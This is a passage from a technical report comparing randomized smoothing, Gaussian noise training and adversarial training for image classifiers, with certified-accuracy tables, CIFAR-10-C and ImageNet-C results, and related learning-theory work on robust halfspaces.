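The expression Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) also appears in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, where it is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies within ε of an error. Here it is an upper limit on the share of errors after a shift of length ε. The two results fit together if we imagine two attackers with the same budget ε. One sees each noisy copy and can alter every copy differently. The other has to alter the image before the program adds the noise, so every copy moves by the same δ. For any such δ,

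$$\Pr[x_0+z+\delta\in E]\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;\Pr[x_0+z\text{ is within }\varepsilon\text{ of }E].$$

With σ = 0.1, μ = 1% and ε = 0.2, the middle term is 37%. The attacker who alters each copy separately can turn at least 37% of them into errors, while the attacker who must shift every copy the same way can turn at most 37% into errors. If the error set is a half-space, both reach exactly 37%, because the shortest path to an error points in the same direction from every copy.

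A half-space is therefore the best error set for the robustness of f at noisy points and the worst one for the robustness of the vote. The middle term reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance from a noisy point to an error of f is at most this ε, and an attacker must move the clean image at least this far to change g's answer.

### What the vote does to the original classifier's errors

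The certificate applies only to g. The table uses the four error sets that earlier illustrated the isoperimetric bound, with σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, and adds an original calculation of where the vote actually changes. All distances are measured from the clean image, and the certified radii assume that μ is known exactly.

| Error set of f | μ | Nearest error of f | Certified radius of g | Actual distance at which g changes |
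|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Everything beyond 5.71 | 1% | 5.71 | 0.233 | 1.36 |
| Ball of radius 100 | 0.006% | 0.233 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Half-space plus a speck 0.01 from the image | 1% | 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

In the last row, f fails after a change of 0.01, and a developer who computed the certificate and then deployed f alone could not learn this from the certificate. The speck is harmless to g because almost none of the noisy copies land in it. Voting also removes part of a bulge in the boundary, as with the ball. But voting can also make g less robust than f. When the errors surround the image at a distance, the noise moves the copies most of the way there, so a shift of 1.36 changes the vote, although f was safe up to 5.71.

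A user who wants the protection has to run the vote for every prediction, though a prediction needs fewer copies than a certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close to call, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can often make the program abstain by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied, but the program will rarely return a wrong label.

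### The objection about exponentially many samples

To certify a radius, the program only needs a lower bound on p, and a sample without errors is the best result it can get. Sutton and colleagues' objection to noise-based certification, that finding even one error may take exponentially many samples, therefore doesn't apply to this certificate. In the earlier example, 2,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 produced no errors, and the half-space formula gave an estimated distance of 0.30 to the nearest error of f. That estimate was not a guarantee for f, but majority voting guarantees a radius of 0.30 for g with the same 95% confidence.

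The number of copies needed for a radius R depends on R/σ and not separately on n. With a unanimous vote and 99.9% confidence, it is about 6.9/Φ(−R/σ):

- 220,000 copies for a radius of 4σ
- 24 million for 5σ
- 7 billion for 6σ

The objection still holds if the length of the noise has to stay fixed as the images grow, as in Sutton and colleagues' theorem. σ then has to shrink, so the number of noisy copies needed to certify a fixed radius grows exponentially. For a 224 × 224 photograph and the earlier noise length of 5.54, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.054, and certifying 0.233 would take about 10⁶⁰ copies.

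Smoothing avoids this problem by using much longer noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a photograph of this size has a length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. This shifts the difficulty from sampling to the network, which has to recognize objects through that noise. The objection still holds for f, because noise is a poor way to find f's nearest errors.

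Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise per pixel, so a program can use four times the σ and certify four times the radius. This is less of a gain than it seems, because copying each pixel of a 56 × 56 perturbation into a 4 × 4 block also makes its L2 norm four times as large.

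### How much accuracy certificates retain

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues trained each base network on noise at the scale used for the vote, because a network that has seen only clean images has no reason to do well on noisy ones. They obtained these results on 500 ImageNet photographs:

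| L2 radius | Listed accuracy of the vote without an attack | Certified accuracy | Listed noise scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The third row seems to contain a mistake. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 is 1.91, so the 19% at radius 2.0 probably comes from σ = 1, where the vote's accuracy without an attack is 44%.

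These radii are small for photographs. A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel value by the full 255 or a thousand values by 8 each, and Ford and colleagues found almost no visible change on ImageNet below 5. Heavier noise enlarges the guaranteed radius but lowers accuracy even without an attack. Still, each certificate holds against every attack within its radius, apart from a 0.1% chance of sampling error, whereas the robustness scores of adversarially trained networks cover only attacks someone has tried.

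The number of images that smoothing can certify depends heavily on whether the base network was trained with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, which gives guarantees in the L1 norm instead of L2. At an L1 radius of 0.5, an early version of smoothing certified 55.7% of images with a noise-trained network and 10.6% without noise training, close to the 10% accuracy of guessing at random among the ten classes.

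Later work has mostly improved the base classifier, because the radius cannot grow for a given p. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training directly for certified accuracy would do better than training on noise. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, so the attack during training targets the base network's average output over noisy copies of an image instead of its output on one image.

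Another approach, denoised smoothing, does not require training the classifier on noise. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, it first passes each noisy copy through a program that removes noise, then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, with f defined as the two steps together. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good at the first step. With an off-the-shelf diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71%.

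More recent methods try to correct the denoiser's errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes some of the lost accuracy to diffusion models misestimating the noise they remove, so that the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier against these errors gave the best L2 certified accuracy at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let the denoising process adapt to the image and account for the information each step uses. On ImageNet, this can improve both certified accuracy and accuracy on unattacked images.

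Certification still takes a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so certifying all 50,000 in the usual validation set would have taken about two months. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network. It reports certifying nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

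*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by using networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. It objects that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. The first objection is fair, but the second is easier to answer than the paper suggests. If α is the chance of a wrong certificate, the number of copies needed for a unanimous vote grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies.

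### Correcting isolated points

Learning theorists also use smoothing when studying whether an algorithm can find a classifier that is provably both accurate and robust. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) addresses this question for data that roughly follow a half-space rule. The standard algorithm fits a polynomial and classifies by its sign, which can be accurate without being robust. For example, the sign of the product of 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates changes whenever one of them crosses zero, so about 55% of points are within 0.01 of a different label. For a single half-space, at most 0.8% of points are that close.

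Their remedy uses the local noise sensitivity of a point x, the probability that noise changes its label:

$$\phi(x)=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\left[f(x)\neq f(x+10r\,z)\right],$$

where r is the distance at which they want robustness. A point is isolated if φ(x) is very high, for example above 0.8, which means that nearly all of its noisy copies have the other label. The corrector estimates φ(x) by sampling and flips the label of isolated points. With two labels and a threshold of one half, this would be exactly the majority vote.

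Suppose that φ(x) is below 0.1, and let y be any point within r of x. Moving from x to y shifts the noise by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. By the Neyman–Pearson calculation, at most Φ(−1.28 + 0.1), or 12%, of the noisy copies of y then have a different label from x. At least 88% have x's label, so the corrector flips y's label if it differs from x's and otherwise keeps it. After the correction, every point within r of x has x's label. When the average of φ is small, φ(x) is below 0.1 for nearly all x.

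The corrector must not flip too many correct labels. For a half-space, at least half of all noise vectors leave a point on its own side, so φ never exceeds one half and no point is isolated. Lange and Vasilyan therefore add limits on noise sensitivity and isolation when they fit the polynomial. The resulting classifier's error exceeds the best half-space's by at most a constant times ε, and only a fraction of order r + ε of the data lies within distance r of a point the classifier labels differently. Their algorithm takes no more time than the standard one, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

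For other shapes, the corrector can destroy the pattern it should preserve. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan give an example in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Noise of scale 10r carries more than 99.9% of copies out of the band, so every point in the band is isolated and the corrector erases the band. The resulting classifier gives one label everywhere, which makes it very robust but wrong throughout the band.

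They replace the corrector with a constraint on gradients. Their polynomial Q(x, a) has one extra coordinate a, which roughly represents distance to the boundary, and its value at a = 0 is the classifier's score. The algorithm requires

$$\lVert\nabla_x Q(x,a)\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Moving x by up to r while lowering a from r to 0 can then never raise Q, because the fall in a outweighs anything that the move in x can add. The same argument from below gives

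$$Q(x,-r)\;\le\;Q(y,0)\;\le\;Q(x,r)\qquad\text{for every } y \text{ within } r \text{ of } x.$$

If the cutoff between the two labels lies outside this range, no perturbation of length up to r changes the label. Computing the exact range of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard, but the two ends of this interval are easy to evaluate. The working algorithm permits tiny violations of the constraint and then smooths Q with Gaussian noise. A slightly wider interval then holds around all but a small share of points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed the extra coordinate.

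The new result covers every kind of classifier for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of standard Gaussian data lies within r of the boundary. The thin band meets this condition with K of about 1.6. The learned classifier is nearly as accurate as the best one of this kind, and the share of data within r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr.

Neither algorithm is practical for images, because both take roughly n^(1/ε²) steps or more (about 10³⁴⁹ for n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1) and image data are far from Gaussian. The results show that robustness need not make this kind of learning much slower.

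In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) start from a finished classifier instead. In their motivating example, a bank buys a loan-approval model in which the seller may have hidden a backdoor. In the task described in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, an algorithm receives the model and samples of the data, and must either reject the model or return a similar one with few points near its boundary. The algorithm must accept the model if it is as robust as the seller promised.

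The method works for any data distribution, but the corrected model's guaranteed radius is smaller than the promised one by a factor of about √n, where n is the input dimension. Zampetakis and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable in such a general setting, up to logarithmic factors. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a promised radius of 0.5 would shrink to a guaranteed radius of about 0.009.

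A simple calculation for the majority vote gives the same factor. If the promise covers only points within r of the input, the noise has to stay within r, so its scale can be at most about r/√n. The vote then certifies a radius of only a few times r/√n. The gradient method for Gaussian data keeps the full radius r because it relies on assumptions about the distribution and about the boundary at every scale.

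## Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training compared

If decision boundaries were flat, lowering the noise error rate μ would also move the nearest error farther away, so Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training would serve the same purpose. In experiments with trained networks, adversarial training also removes most errors under noise, but on photographs Gaussian augmentation usually moves the nearest error only slightly farther away.

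### An average over a shell and a maximum over a ball

For one image x with label y, the two methods minimize these quantities:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta,x+z,y)}_{\text{average loss, almost all at distance } \sigma\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}_{\text{worst loss within distance } \varepsilon}$$

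Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that a low average loss on the shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it. The worst loss in a ball is at least as high as the loss at every point in it, including the clean image.

The perturbations also differ greatly in length. When Kireev and colleagues tuned both methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best adversarial radius was 0.1, and the best noise scale was 0.05 if every training image received noise. Noise at σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.77, nearly 28 times the radius, so a noisy copy almost never lands inside the adversarial ball. If the decision boundary were flat, the two settings would still require about the same distance between an image and the boundary, because an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.05 would put the nearest error at a distance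 of 0.116.

### Slope and curvature of the loss

For very short perturbations, a Taylor expansion shows what each method penalizes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

$$L(x+v)\approx L(x)+g\cdot v+\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv .$$

In the average over Gaussian noise, the term g·z cancels, because z and −z are equally likely. An attacker chooses v along g, so for small ε this term dominates:

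$$\text{noise: } L+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } L+\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2 .$$

The trace of H, written tr H, is the sum of the second derivatives along all n coordinates. Noise training therefore penalizes the total curvature of the loss, and adversarial training penalizes its slope. If the loss were linear in the pixels, noise would not change it on average, but an attack would still raise it.

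For the usual loss functions, slope and curvature are related. In a two-class problem, let f be the score of the correct class (the logarithm of its odds), p the predicted probability of that class, and L = ln(1 + e^(−f)). Writing Δf for the sum of the second derivatives of the score gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=p(1-p)\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2-(1-p)\,\Delta f,\qquad \lVert g\rVert_2=(1-p)\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2 .$$

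Both expressions contain the gradient of the score. If the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies, the Δf terms cancel on average, and the noise penalty depends only on the squared gradient. Kireev and colleagues cite Bishop (1995) for the equivalence between training with small perturbations and penalizing gradients.

For a linear score f = w·x + b, the agreement holds for perturbations of any length. The worst attack of length ε lowers f by ε‖w‖, and noise adds a random term with standard deviation σ‖w‖. At a fixed f, both training losses grow with ‖w‖. Both methods therefore favour a larger f/‖w‖, which is the distance from the image to the boundary.

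A network can also reduce its loss in noise by increasing Δf, the Laplacian of its score f, instead of reducing the gradient. The average score of the noisy copies is about f + (σ²/2)Δf, so increasing Δf raises this average relative to the clean image's score. The error rate in noise then falls, but the nearest error need not move farther from the clean image.

The expansion is also inaccurate for perturbations with a length of 2.77. Kireev and colleagues checked this by penalizing the gradient directly and measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five severities each. The penalty raised average accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%, while L2 adversarial training reached 83.4%, so the small-perturbation approximation accounts for less than half of the gain from adversarial training.

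### What adversarial training does to errors in noise

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also reduces errors under noise. Kireev and colleagues later varied the L2 training radius and found that a small radius is enough to reduce these errors. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| L2 training radius | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
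|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

The noise in this test has average lengths from 2.2 to 5.3, more than 20 times the radius of 0.1 used in adversarial training. Adversarial training at that radius still raised accuracy in noise by 36 percentage points, without using any random noise. That is about four fifths of the improvement achieved by the best network trained on noise, which reached 90.8%.

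A flat boundary would produce this kind of effect. At σ = 0.1, increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the error rate from 16% to 2.3%. At large radii, accuracy under noise declines again. Kireev and colleagues attribute such declines to the trade-off with clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies more clean images also misclassifies more corrupted ones.

The thresholding network for MNIST remains an exception, as adversarial training made it worse in noise.

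### What noise training does to the nearest error

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured the reverse effect on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 on half of the images in each batch, then attacked it with PGD and DDN, another gradient-based attack. They also trained against learned noise, where a second network learns the noise distribution that confuses the classifier most. Because this network must treat every pixel independently, it can choose the kind of noise but can't direct a perturbation toward the classifier's decision boundary.

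| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attacks up to 0.12 | Share of clean accuracy kept | Median noise length that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 55% | 39 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 65% | 75 |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 66% | 137 |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 96% | not listed |

Gaussian training nearly doubled the tolerated noise length and improved accuracy under attack by eight points. Learned noise raised the tolerated length by another 80%, but accuracy under attack by only one point. If r had grown in proportion to the tolerated noise, as it would with a flat boundary, learned noise should have improved accuracy under attack much more. The adversarially trained network kept nearly all of its correct answers, although it started with far fewer.

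A limit of 0.12 is tiny for a photograph of this size. If the boundary is flat, any image with an error rate below 40% at σ = 0.5 has its nearest error farther away than 0.12. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet networks classified 65.2% of noisy test images correctly at σ = 0.4 and 59.7% at σ = 0.6. If the ResNet-50 performs about as well, the half-space formula predicts roughly 60% accuracy under this attack instead of 49%. This comparison is rough because it combines different architectures. Under much larger attacks the gain can disappear, as it did for the network trained on uniform noise in *PRBench*.

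Sutton and colleagues found even less benefit. They added uniform noise to every training image for nine of their two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, then attacked the networks along one gradient direction with steps up to 5. The table shows their test results, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Largest change per pixel value in training | Typical noise length | Clean accuracy | Correct images with a successful attack | Mean L2 length of the attack |
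|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 84.1% | 90% | 1.01 |

The share of successful attacks hardly changes, but it is an insensitive measure because it counts every success up to a length of 5. Errors could move from a distance of 0.5 to 2 without affecting it. The mean length is more informative, and it rises with training noise. Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network is more likely to misclassify them without any attack, which removes them from the average.

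The mean length is shorter after training with the lightest noise than after training without noise. Light noise training may have brought errors closer to the inputs, or it may have made the attack more effective by making the gradient a better guide to the boundary. A stronger attack on the same networks could distinguish between these explanations.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial training with added noise on a small Fashion-MNIST network. Adversarial training again gave the most protection. At an attack strength of 0.1 it kept 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for noise added inside the network with a carefully chosen shape. The Gaussian baseline added noise to the input during both training and testing. At σ = 0.45 it protected about as well as the shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, but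 worse against strong ones.

### More noisy copies or more images

One obstacle to noise training is that low error rates in noise do not carry over well to new images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise scale:

| σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
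| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

Training draws fresh noise each time, so the network cannot memorize individual noisy copies, but it can learn the region around each of the 50,000 training images. At σ = 0.15, an error rate of 0.1% corresponds to a flat boundary at a distance of 0.46, and an error rate of 22.5% to one at 0.11. These distances only illustrate the gap, because real errors cluster on certain images. Some of the test error may be unavoidable, since heavy noise hides detail in such small images.

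Ford and colleagues note that Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found the same problem with adversarial training, where robustness on the training images did not generalize to test images. In both cases, training on more perturbed versions of the same images does not make up for having too few different images.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the shortage of training images by generating them. They trained a ResNet-34 to decide whether a curve drawn in a 60 × 60 greyscale image crosses itself, using 66 million images without repeating any. A program supplied the correct labels.

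Ordinary training gave 98.75% accuracy on clean images, but only 12.86% under a PGD attack with L2 changes of up to 0.15. So even this much clean data did not make the classifier robust. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. This fits the half-space formula, which puts the nearest error 0.15 away when the error rate at σ = 0.08 is 3%.

The remaining failures were mostly on difficult curves, where a small change to the curve itself would create or remove a crossing. Kindermans and Staats could measure this because they controlled the program that drew the curves. They describe noise training as widening the region the training data cover, so that small attacks no longer produce unfamiliar kinds of input.

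At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network kept 96.50% accuracy under L2 attacks of length up to 0.15 and 88.52% under attacks up to 0.30. Kindermans and Staats regard 0.30 as the fair comparison because it allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 does in the smaller image. Robustness fell slightly with resolution on that comparison, but rose at a fixed L2 length. They expect noise training to help less on photographs, which have more dimensions, ambiguous labels and far fewer examples. Their result shows that noise training can produce substantial L2 robustness when data are plentiful and labels are exact.

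### Overfitting to one noise scale

Training with noise of a fixed scale can also make a network worse on images with less noise, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of scale σ = 0.05 added to every image, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise scales from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest slightly below σ = 0.05 and higher on either side, including on clean images. The expansion allows this bowl shape. Almost every training input lay about 2.77 from its clean original, and nothing in the objective controlled the loss on the clean image itself.

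A simple remedy is to leave half the images in each batch clean. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from the published results for every corruption except Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
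| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |

When Gaussian noise is added to every training image, the entire gain in accuracy comes from the noise corruptions, and average accuracy on the others falls slightly. When noise is added to half of the images, training also helps with other corruptions, and it matches adversarial training once the noise corruptions are excluded. Noise training's apparent lead over adversarial training, 85.0% to 83.4%, comes from including noise corruptions in the test.

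Kireev and colleagues tuned each method by trying several settings and keeping the one that did best on the 15 test corruptions. This favours every method somewhat, perhaps unequally, since they tried eight adversarial radii but only five noise scales. For the adversarial methods, they repeated the selection on four separate validation corruptions and again chose the L2 radius of 0.1, but they did not report this check for Gaussian noise. The results are therefore safer to read as a tie than as a win for either method.

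The remedy is less complete on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adding noise to half of the images raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 47.5% to 55.2%, but the loss still had a local peak near σ = 0.2, about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45. With noise on every image, accuracy fell to 46.7% even at the best scale tried, σ = 0.001. The researchers also attribute this drop to σ-overfitting, but noise that small is only about a quarter of one brightness level, and a drop of 0.8 points may be within the variation between training runs.

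Adversarial training did not show the problem, and adding clean images to its batches made little difference. Kireev and colleagues used a one-step attack that moves every image by exactly ε, so their training inputs also lay at a single distance from the clean images. This means the result can't be explained by training on the maximum loss over the whole ball, which would limit the loss at the centre too. They suggest that adversarial training probably avoided the problem because its perturbations were much shorter. A network has less room to behave differently at the centre when the training inputs are only 0.1 away.

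σ-overfitting may also account for part of the accuracy loss that Sutton and colleagues found, because they applied noise of nearly constant length to every training image and then tested on clean ones. Ford and colleagues' training is less prone to this problem because it mixes light and heavy noise.

### The dispute over corrupted images

Ford and colleagues expected adversarial training to help with image corruptions, and their CIFAR-10 results supported this. Average accuracy over 15 corruptions was 76.3% for the ordinary network, 80.9% after adversarial training and 81.2% after training with noise up to σ = 0.1. Training with noise up to σ = 0.4 reduced average accuracy to 74.7%.

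Rusak and colleagues found the opposite for adversarial training on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the benchmark. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 29.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one, and a ResNet-152 had 35.0% compared with 45.0%. Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on corruptions other than noise, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

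Much of the disagreement comes from the training radius. Rusak and colleagues tested published networks whose radii other researchers had chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues varied the radius on CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel value:

- 74.5% accuracy on corrupted images after ordinary training
- 82.7% after adversarial training at 1/255
- 73.8% after adversarial training at 8/255, the usual setting

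No single radius suits every corruption. With L2 training, frost needed a radius of 0.05 and impulse noise a radius of 0.5.

The radius does not explain every result, since the network that Ford and colleagues tested was trained at 8/255 and still did better than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference in exact numbers to a larger architecture and other training settings, and the two lists of corruptions also differ slightly. A small radius prevents the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw, but it brings little benefit on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, L2 adversarial training at the best radius reached 48.4%, less than one point above ordinary training.

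File compression is another complication. When Ford and colleagues added the most severe Gaussian noise to images in memory, a noise-trained ImageNet network classified them with 57% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 10% on the benchmark's published images, which had the same corruption but were saved as JPEGs. People can hardly see how compression changes the noise, which suggests that the network had learned to handle one exact kind of noise rather than noise in general.

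### Fog and low contrast

Both training methods make networks worse at recognizing pictures in fog or with reduced contrast. The table shows Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at the highest severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Tuning the radius reduces this damage but does not remove it. In the experiment by Kireev and colleagues, even a radius of 0.01 lowered average accuracy on both corruptions. Larger radii lowered it further, while accuracy under Gaussian noise improved up to a radius of 0.2.

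Yin and colleagues (2019) explained the pattern by spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies represent fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so noise swamps fine detail first. A network trained on noise therefore learns to depend more on coarse structure, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Yin and colleagues found this trade-off with both training methods.

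Blur removes fine detail, so a network that depends on coarse structure should classify blurred images more accurately. The results of Kireev and colleagues partly test this prediction. L2 adversarial training improved accuracy on all four kinds of blur. Training with Gaussian noise on every image lowered accuracy on three of them, but adding noise to only half of the images improved accuracy on all four, so σ-overfitting probably caused the drops.

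Low frequency alone cannot explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy much more on fog than on brightness. Brightening a whole picture is also mostly a low-frequency change, and at the highest severity it moves a CIFAR-10 image farther than fog does (12.95 against 10.20). Yet adversarial training at radius 0.1 lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on brightened images, compared with 11 points on foggy ones.

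Fog and reduced contrast also shrink the differences between an object and its background, while brightening mostly preserves them. Training on perturbations makes a network less sensitive to small differences in pixel values, so it may also become less sensitive to an object that differs only slightly from its background. This would explain why the damage grows with the training radius, but it is a conjecture that none of these experiments tested directly.

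In their Fashion-MNIST experiments, Preble and colleagues added noise inside the network, with mixed results. Equal, independent noise lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 23% to 16%, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. It also lowered accuracy on brightened images from 57% to 44%, so brightness is not harmless in every setting. When they shaped the noise to match the internal changes that reduced contrast causes, accuracy on low-contrast images rose to 49%.

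### One goal or two

The two methods use very different perturbations but damage performance on the same two corruptions, so they probably change networks in a similar way. This supports Ford and colleagues' view that noise errors and adversarial examples are one problem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also implies that an adversarial defence can make a classifier robust to attacks at noisy points only if it achieves a low error rate under noise.

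The best training settings for handling corruptions and for resisting attacks differ, which suggests that the two are not a single goal. A training radius of 0.1 was best for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, whereas researchers who study L2 attacks commonly train at 0.5. A developer who selects the network that best resists attacks will therefore not get the one that does best on corruptions. The learned-noise result is stronger evidence against a single goal, because tolerance to noise rose by 80% while resistance to attacks barely changed.

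The direction of the noise accounts for much of this gap. Independent pixel noise puts only 1/n of its variance along the normal u, the one direction that moves an input toward or away from a flat boundary. Preble and colleagues compared differently shaped noise with the same total variance inside their network. Under AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD, at strength 0.16, accuracy was zero without noise, 4% with equal, independent noise, and 8% when the amount could vary between units. It rose to 33% when the noise also followed the correlations that attacks produce. Adversarial training goes further by choosing a direction for each perturbation separately.

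When the radius is small, adversarial training also takes less time than people often assume. With a one-step attack, Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training. Noise training is still the natural choice for the base network in randomized smoothing.
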